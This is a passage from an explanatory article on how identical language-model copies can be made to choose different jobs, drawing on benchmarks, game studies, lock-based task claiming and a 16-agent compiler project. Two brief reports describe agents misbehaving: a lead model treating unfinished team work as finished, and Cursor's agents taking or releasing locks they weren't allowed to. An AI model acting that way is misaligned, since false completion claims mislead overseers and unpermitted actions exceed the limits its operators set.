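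Unreadable replies could also have contributed. The agents answer in a structured format, and the software repairs common mistakes. If it still can't read a reply, that agent waits, and the other agent gets whatever it names. A formatting failure can therefore turn a small difference in wording into a different action, but something else must first make the wording differ, because identical replies are either both readable or both unreadable.

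The figures for temperature 0.7 imply that waiting was common under sampling. If every useful step had taken two targets, one for each agent, a team that failed would have had at most three useful steps in ten, because a fourth would have finished the job. Since 87.3% of teams failed, at most 39% of all steps could then have been useful. The actual share was 46.9%, so in some steps only one agent took a target while the other waited, either by choice or after an unreadable reply.

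The 19.5% figure is also a poor estimate of how often rounding changes a choice. Once the agents have acted differently, their prompts contain different histories, so one choice changed by rounding early in an episode could lead to several later splits. Yuan and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so attributing the splits to rounding is an inference. A small unreported difference between the two prompts would have the same effect.

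Whatever their cause, the differences between agents were of little practical use. The agents differed in about two steps out of ten, which was enough for only one team to finish. With sampling, they differed in nearly half of the steps, but seven out of eight teams still failed.

### Why predicting a copy fails

Several methods for coordinating language models rely on *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about another's beliefs and intentions. Exact copies cannot choose different targets by predicting each other's choice and avoiding it, because they make the same prediction p and respond with the same target r(p). In the competitive game, each copy avoids the predicted target, so r(p) ≠ p. The other copy also picks r(p), so the prediction is always wrong.

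In the cooperative game, each copy chooses the target it predicts the other will choose, so r(p) = p. Any prediction is therefore correct, because both copies act on it.

DivvyBench shows this contrast in agents that are close to identical. At temperature 0.7 and with Leader and Follower labels, agents given a standard theory-of-mind prompt correctly predicted their partner's target in 34.3% of opening steps in the competitive game. In later steps, when they could also see their partner's past moves, they were correct 30.5% of the time. In the cooperative game, where they hardly needed these predictions, they were correct about 92% of the time in both opening and later steps.

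Predicting raised success in the competitive game from 40.7% to 72.7%. The agents sampled their predictions separately, and if one expected red and the other expected blue, they often chose different targets. This extra sampling made them more likely to diverge, even though most of the predictions were wrong. In the cooperative game, the same variety reduced success from 96.7% to 86.7%.

### Randomness that separates copies also keeps them from meeting

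This trade-off is exact for two copies that draw from the same distribution. If each picks target k with probability pₖ, they meet with probability Σpₖ² and split the rest of the time, so any change that makes splitting more likely makes meeting less likely by the same amount. Larger groups meet less often. If each agent goes to the agreed target 95% of the time, two agents meet in 90% of attempts and five agents in 77%.

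The same applies to differences in what the copies see. Yuan and colleagues repeated the game with one agent's list of targets in reverse order. Under the plain instructions, competitive success rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, and cooperative success fell from 96.7% to zero. The agents mostly took the first item on their own list, so reversing one list led them to choose different targets.

Agents with the fuller instructions did much better, finishing 99.3% of competitive episodes, 93.3% of cooperative ones and 83.3% of mixed ones. The rules included a notice that the lists might be in different orders, and in 61.7% of their decisions these agents sorted the targets by name. This gave them a common order again, which they could use either to meet or to split up.

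Rounding noise has the same drawback as sampling, on a smaller scale. It can change which token an agent picks whenever the top candidates are nearly tied, whether the task requires agents to choose differently or alike. Agents that relied on it to divide work would sometimes diverge when they needed to make the same choice.

### Breaking a loop with waiting rules and node numbers

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests symmetry breaking in a ring of agents. Each agent picks one of two colours and tries to differ from both neighbours. The rings have 3, 5 or 11 agents, and with an odd number at least one neighbouring pair must always match. Neighbours that share a colour can keep switching at the same time, so they continue to match.

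Each agent was a separate call to the same model at temperature 1.0. It saw its own and its neighbours' past colours and could keep private notes between rounds. Each setting had five runs of 15 rounds. In the table, 100% means that the number of conflicts stayed at the lowest possible level throughout, and 0% means that the average number of conflicts was no lower than at the start.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
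|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI reasoning model) | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Random baseline | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Simple program that updates its colour with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

Over 15 rounds, the GPT-4.1 nano agents barely improved on where they started, even though they had private randomness, assuming the service drew each sample separately. The model probably gave switching such a high probability that sampling almost never produced anything else. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to escape the loop.

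On the two smaller rings, o3 did only slightly better than the random baseline. Its main advantage was that it kept a good arrangement once it had found one. It made conflicts worse in at most 1.3% of rounds, compared with 13 to 33% for the baseline. Over the game, its notes developed from a simple rule about avoiding the neighbours' colours to rules such as "wait one turn before switching to see if neighbors resolve it".

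A waiting rule alone can't separate identical agents, since they would all wait and then all switch. It works when some agents adopt it earlier than others. In one run on the ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and the ring settled a step later. When Parsaee and colleagues gave o3's finished notes to o3-mini, o3-mini escaped the loop on the ring of three in two of three trials.

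In a few extra runs, GPT-5.1 found a different solution. It proposed in its notes that when all agents keep clashing, the one with the smallest node number should switch and the others should stay. On a ring of three, this immediately leaves one conflict, the minimum. This rule needs no randomness, because every prompt included the agent's own number and its neighbours' numbers. LoopBench agents were therefore never anonymous, and the benchmark measures whether a model notices and uses a difference it has been given, not whether identical copies can separate without one.

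### Games that reward different choices

Hidden differences between players can also make results from simpler games harder to interpret. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies play one-round games without communication. Each copy was shown the payoffs, told that the other player ran the same model, and asked to state a probability for each action. Software then calculated the expected payoff from the two sets of probabilities, so the models only had to state suitable probabilities and didn't have to make random choices themselves.

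A score of 0 corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. In the simplest game that rewards different actions, two copies that each wrote 50% for both actions would score 0. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 in games of this type, the lowest results for any type of game. In that simplest game, a score of −0.5 means that both copies put about 85% on the same action. The same tendency helped Gemma 3 12B do well in games that reward matching actions.

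Two commercial models did far better, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games that reward different actions. In the simplest game, that would mean taking different actions about 93% of the time, while copies with nothing to tell them apart can't exceed 50%. The high scores are therefore possible only if something in the prompts distinguished the players. The commercial models probably used that difference and the weaker ones did not. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a player number that could break the tie, but their software queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2.

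Other tests openly give the players distinct roles. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) built two navigation puzzles in which one agent must go first. In the Narrow Tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends and must swap places, but the middle tile holds only one agent. The puzzle is modeled on a video of two Waymo cars that each tried to yield to the other. Pairs of agents running the same model nearly always succeeded. Over 50 episodes, Grok 4.1 Fast never failed and GPT-5.2 failed in 2%.

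The Brittle Bridge was harder. Two agents start on the same side of a five-tile bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, so one has to cross while the other waits. The agents lose one point per turn and 1,000 if the bridge collapses. Grok failed in 14% of 50 episodes and lost about 150 points on average, so nearly all of its failures were collapses. GPT-5.2 failed in 10% but lost only 13 points on average. A single collapse would have added 20 points to that average, so its failures were slow crossings.

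Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that the players could equally well reverse. They wanted to stop agents from assuming agreements that their partners had never made. With Grok, the bridge stopped collapsing, but the failure rate rose to 30% because each agent waited for the other to step on first. When two agents are alike, every division of roles is arbitrary, so an agent that refuses arbitrary choices can't take a role.

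*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence, since most of its tasks reward matching. The exception is a bargaining game in which a blue and an orange player divide discs on a board. Each player assigns every disc to itself or to the other, and both lose points on any disc they disagree about. GPT-oss-120B, paired with recorded human choices, did about as well as a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. In this game, the players' colours and positions already distinguish them. More reasoning barely changed the model's average payoff (28.2 points at the low setting and 29.0 at the high one, averaged over two model sizes).

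### Copies that try to differ in the same way

Even when a model understands that it should differ from its copy, both may choose the same unusual answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people open questions such as "name any city in the world". Depending on the condition, subjects only had to give a valid answer, or were told that they would earn a reward for matching another player, or for differing from one. Each model answered each of twelve questions 50 times under each condition.

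| What the instructions rewarded | Pairs of people with the same answer | Pairs of copies with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 4% | 27% |

Copies of a model gave the same city, colour or flower more than half the time when they had no reason to. They matched less often when given an incentive to differ, but on average they still matched about seven times as often as people did. Rates for individual models ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, which matched its copy as often when told to differ as when told to match.

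The similarity extends to different models. When the instructions rewarded differing, the average match rate over all pairings of models was 8%, lower than for copies but twice the human rate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which Ballestero and colleagues cite, also found that language models often give similar answers to open-ended requests.

The models gave matching answers even though they understood the task and could list plenty of possible answers when asked. Their written reasoning in the differing condition was mostly about choosing something obscure. That is a sensible plan against a human opponent, but two copies that follow it in the same way can end up at the same obscure city. Telling a model that the other player was an exact copy led it to write more about randomizing but lowered the match rate by only 2 percentage points. The highest available temperatures also reduced matches,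 but not to the human level, and they made copies worse at matching when the task rewarded matching.

Ballestero and colleagues got a larger improvement by asking each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as existed, and then pick one uniformly at random. Copies that did this matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models under the ordinary instruction to differ. Uniform random picks from 100 answers would match 1% of the time, or somewhat more for questions with fewer valid answers, such as those about months or letters, so the models' picks were still far from random. When one copy picked from a list and the other followed the ordinary instruction, they matched only 4% of the time, partly because the two copies had different instructions.

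Prompts of this kind only spread out the randomness that sampling provides, so at temperature 0 two copies with identical logits would still pick the same entry. But a list of 100 items contains many places where several next words are about equally good, so it might give rounding noise more chances to change the final pick than a one-word answer would. Ballestero and colleagues sampled their answers, so their results don't show whether rounding noise has this effect.

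### Testing role choice with batch noise on and off

None of these studies compared the same role choice with batch noise present and absent. DivvyBench at temperature 0 comes closest, and a modest extension of it would show whether rounding separated the agents. Researchers could launch the same pair of identically worded agents many times under four conditions:

- **No batch noise:** the server runs in batch-invariant mode.
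- **Shared batches:** an ordinary server processes both agents together at every step.
- **Separate batches:** the agents run on two ordinary servers with independent traffic.
- **Sampling:** the agents run in batch-invariant mode at temperature 1.0 with different seeds, which shows what private randomness achieves on the same task.

Without batch noise, the agents should make the same choice every time. If they didn't, something else would be the cause, such as an unnoticed difference between their prompts. Agents that share a batch should also choose alike nearly every time, because most servers use position-invariant kernels. If the agents then split only when they ran in separate batches, rounding would be the cause.

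The opening step matters most because the agents' histories may differ after it. For each launch, the researchers would need to record the first token at which the two replies differ, whether the software could read both replies, and which targets the agents chose. They would also need many launches, because if rounding gave the agents different targets in 1% of opening steps, it would take about 300 launches to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

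## Differences supplied on purpose

An operator who starts several copies of a model can make them differ without relying on the hardware, by numbering them, assigning their jobs, giving them different random numbers, or letting them claim jobs from a shared list. The examples below all use four copies and four jobs, A, B, C and D.

### A number in the prompt

The cheapest method adds one line to each prompt.

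1. A script writes "You are copy 1" in the first prompt, "You are copy 2" in the second, and so on.
2. Every prompt lists the jobs in the same order.
3. Every prompt contains the rule that copy 1 takes the first job, copy 2 the second, and so on.

The four copies take jobs A, B, C and D without exchanging a message, using a few tokens each. If there are more jobs than copies, copy 1 can take the first, fifth and ninth.

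Instructions for acting on a role label matter as much as the label itself. When Yuan and colleagues labelled two agents Leader and Follower but didn't tell them how to divide the targets, no team finished the competitive ball game at temperature 0. The agents also needed to know when to divide the targets. When the instructions left out whether a target had to be shared or split, success in the mixed game fell from 99.3% to 18.0%, even though the agents kept their labels.

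The line also has to differ between copies. Qi and colleagues point out that if two agents run the same strategy with a built-in priority, each may claim priority over the other. The same could happen if all four prompts contained "You go first".

Numbers are rigid, too. If copy 3 crashes, nobody does job C, because the rule gives it to no one else.

### A coordinator

A coordinator can assign jobs as the copies report that they are ready, giving job A to the first, job B to the second, and so on. If the copy with job C crashes and stops answering, the coordinator gives C to another copy.

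The coordinator can be an ordinary program or another instance of the model, but identical copies can't simply appoint one of themselves, since that is the leader-election problem again. In practice, the user determines the coordinator. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the documentation for its programming agent, describes an experimental feature in which the session the user opened is the lead for as long as it runs. The lead starts the other sessions, names them, and can give each its own instructions. In one example, it starts three sessions to review the same code, one for security, one for performance and one for test coverage. Each role is a specific job, so the copies need no further rule.

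Anthropic warns that a language model acting as lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, or treats the team's work as finished when it isn't. Token use rises in proportion to the number of sessions, and coordination takes more effort as the team grows. The documentation recommends starting with three to five teammates and giving each five or six tasks.

### Different seeds and system randomness

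Four copies with different seeds and a temperature above 0 have private randomness. But the seed isn't part of the model's input, so a prompt can't tie seed 3 to job C. Each copy picks a job at random. Even if it picks all four with equal probability, the copies take four different jobs only 4!/4⁴ of the time, or 9.4%, and on average they cover 2.7 of the four. Different seeds are therefore better suited to getting four attempts at one problem than to dividing four jobs in one go. An operator who can set the seeds can usually edit the prompts too, and putting a different number in each prompt works better.

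Agents that can run commands can also get different random numbers from the operating system. Operating systems collect unpredictable details, such as the exact timing of hardware events, and turn them into random bits that programs can read. Suppose the shared prompt instructs each copy to fetch a 64-bit random number with a tool. Under greedy decoding with identical logits, all four copies write the same command but get different results, so their contexts differ from then on. This works on fully deterministic servers and on services with no seed setting.

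Having each copy get a random number from a tool fails if the copies' machines all started from one snapshot and return the same bits, or if software between the copies and the system stores the first result and reuses it. It also fails if a copy skips the tool and makes up a number, since the numbers and passwords that models invent often repeat.

The copies still need a way to turn their random numbers into jobs. Each copy could divide its number by 4 and use the remainder to choose a job, but the chance that all four choose different jobs would again be 9.4%. The copies do far better if they compare their numbers.

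### From random numbers to an order

The copies can use their numbers as the long random names described earlier. Suppose they fetch 5,120, 812, 9,334 and 3,071 and post them in a shared file. They take roles in ascending order, so the copy with 812 takes A, 3,071 takes B, 5,120 takes C and 9,334 takes D. No copy can choose until the file contains all four numbers, because a late number can shift everyone's place in the order. If one copy crashes before it posts, the other three wait forever unless the rule includes a time limit.

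Patil and colleagues extend the XOR game to n players and n actions, with a reward only if all the actions differ. They prove that identical players who each generate and share k random bits solve this game with the same probability that they can use those bits to agree on an order. If all the bit strings differ, the players can sort them and each take a different action. If two strings are equal, those two players have the same information and choose the same action, so the group fails. The chance of success is therefore the chance that all n strings differ, which is the birthday problem again with 2ᵏ possible birthdays. For four players, this is 9.4% with 2 bits each and 97.7% with 8. The proof assumes that the shared bits are the players' only randomness. If players with equal strings could also toss private coins, they would sometimes choose different actions by luck, and the two probabilities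 would no longer be exactly equal.

The theorem builds on *On Learning to Coordinate* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2003), which proved that programs with a limited number of random bits are more powerful at learning to coordinate than any deterministic program. Patil and colleagues interpret this line of work as showing that players without identifiers need random bits.

### Noise needs a rule

Patil and colleagues built the protocol into a neural network that controls every agent in a team with the same weights. At each time step, every agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, and all agents see all the numbers. Each agent then ignores those with lower numbers by giving them an attention score of −∞, which makes their attention weight zero. If four agents draw 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first attends to no other agent, the second to one, the third to two and the fourth to three. All of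 them still see every task. The network therefore computes something different for each agent, and it can learn a different action for each rank during training.

The table shows the share of XOR games each method won.

| Method | Two players, greedy | Two players, sampled | Three players, greedy | Three players, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Six standard methods | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.22 |
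| Same network, dropout instead of ranks | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.22 |
| Agents that act one after another in a fixed order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores of 0.5 and 0.22 match what independent, uniform random draws would give. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, adds ordinary noise without any ranking, and it did no better than such draws would.

A second test used a simplified version of combat in the video game StarCraft. The networks trained on a small battle and then fought a larger one without further training. With random ranks, the team won 83.2% of the small battles and 49.7% of the larger ones. With dropout, or with neither ranks nor dropout, it won all of the small battles and none of the larger ones. Patil and colleagues conclude that the difference came from the structure of the ranking rather than the noise.

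That conclusion is reasonable, but the dropout test supports it only weakly. Software normally switches dropout off once training ends, and the paper doesn't specify whether it stayed on. If it was off, the test shows only that noise during training doesn't help. Even with ranks, a network trained with two players and three actions never won with three players, and training with five players failed altogether, probably because random play earns a reward only 3.8% of the time.

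In a game where agents collect food that keeps reappearing in random places, the version without ranks did about as well as the version with them. The agents in that game see different things anyway. According to Patil and colleagues, differences that the environment happens to supply are enough as long as conditions stay as they were in training. Rounding noise is a difference of this kind, but conditions on a server change with the traffic. The noise may change a word in one copy's text, but no rule connects that word to job B.

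### The first claim wins

A shared task list needs neither numbers nor random draws. Suppose all four copies reason alike and always try the first free job.

1. All four ask the storage system for job A at nearly the same moment.
2. The system handles the requests one at a time. The third copy's request happens to arrive first, so the system records that copy as the owner and refuses the other three.
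3. The three refused copies all ask for B. One gets it.
4. The remaining two ask for C, and the last copy takes D.

The copies make ten requests in total (4 + 3 + 2 + 1), and every job gets exactly one owner.

This doesn't contradict Angluin's proof, because the storage system is not one of the identical processes. It accepts one copy's request and rejects the others, which makes the copies' states differ. Timing only has to put the requests in some order. The order need not be random, independent or fair, and the work would still get done if the same copy won every time. Rounding noise has a much harder condition to meet, because it must push the copies towards different jobs.

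The method works because every copy receives the result. If the system picked an owner for job A without telling the copies, all four would carry on with A. Checking that a job is free and claiming it must also be a single step. Otherwise, two copies can both see on the list that A is free before either writes its name there. Anthropic's agent teams prevent this by locking the file during a claim.

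Agents can handle locks badly. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, described equal agents that claimed tasks through a shared file. Some held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. The lock covered the whole file, so the agents probably spent much of their time waiting for it. In a later post, Cursor said that agents also tried to take or release locks when they weren't allowed to, and that more prompting didn't help.

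A program can release forgotten locks after a time limit, but then another copy may take a job that a slow copy is still working on.

### Sixteen copies building a compiler

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the experiment. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the instances wrote 100,000 lines of code that can compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

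There was no coordinator. Each instance worked on its own copy of the code and exchanged changes through git, a system that tracks versions of files. To claim a task, an instance put a text file with a name like "parse_if_statement.txt" into a shared folder. If two instances tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to pick another. After finishing its task, an instance merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.

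Git doesn't detect when two different file names mean the same thing, so two instances that described the same task in different words could both have claimed it. Similar copies have a small advantage here because they are more likely to choose the same name and discover the clash.

The locks worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each instance could take a different one. They stopped helping when the team reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was one huge task. Carlini found that every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen instances achieved no more than one would have.

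Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault lay in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. Each instance had a different selection, so the instances found different bugs in different files.

The instances still often rewrote functions that already existed in the code, and Carlini gave one of them the job of merging the duplicates. He gave others fixed roles too, such as improving the compiler's speed or writing documentation. Because the project combined locks, random selections and roles, it doesn't show how well any one of them would have worked alone.

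### What each method needs

| Method | What it requires | How it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or role in the prompt | A different prompt for each copy and a dividing rule | Duplicate numbers, or a crashed copy whose job nobody takes | A few tokens |
| Coordinator | One process that is already different | It stops early, crashes or becomes a bottleneck | An extra process and messages |
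| Different seeds | Sampling and control over the seeds | Copies pick the same job by chance | Retries |
| System randomness through a tool | Tool access, and a shared file for comparing numbers | Cloned machines, invented numbers, or a copy that never posts | One tool call and a wait |
| First claim wins | Shared storage that checks and claims in one step | Forgotten locks, or work that nobody has split into jobs | Refused claims and queuing |

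When the list of jobs is fixed and the number of copies is known, few methods work better than putting a different number in each copy's prompt. A shared task list suits work that changes along the way or jobs of very different lengths, because whichever copy is free takes the next job.

### Repeatable runs with different roles

Developers often want copies that differ from each other but behave exactly the same way each time they run. In Carlini's tests, a full run took too long, so each instance could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The selection differed between machines but stayed the same for each instance, so if a test passed yesterday and failed today, the failure could be attributed to a change in the code rather than in the selection. Random selections overlap, so sixteen independent selections of 10% cover about 81% of the tests, whereas splitting the tests into sixteen numbered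 parts would cover them all.

The same approach works for the text that copies write. On a server in deterministic mode, a copy's output depends only on its prompt, settings and seed. If the prompts contain different numbers, the copies can share a seed and still do different jobs, and each copy writes the same text in every rerun. If the prompts are identical, the operator can give each copy its own seed and record it. When copy 3 makes a mistake, a developer can rerun it alone, provided its tools return the same results as before.

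If an operator sets each copy's seed by adding the copy's number to a base seed, runs with nearby bases can share seeds. With four copies, a base of 7,000 gives seeds 7,001 to 7,004, and a base of 7,001 gives seeds 7,002 to 7,005, so three of the copies in the second run repeat draws from the first. Scrambling the base and the copy number together avoids this.

Locks and system randomness give different results from run to run, but an operator can replay a run by logging which copy won each job, or which number each copy received, and supplying the same results in the rerun. Rounding noise is much harder to replay, because it depends on server state that a customer of a hosted model can't see.
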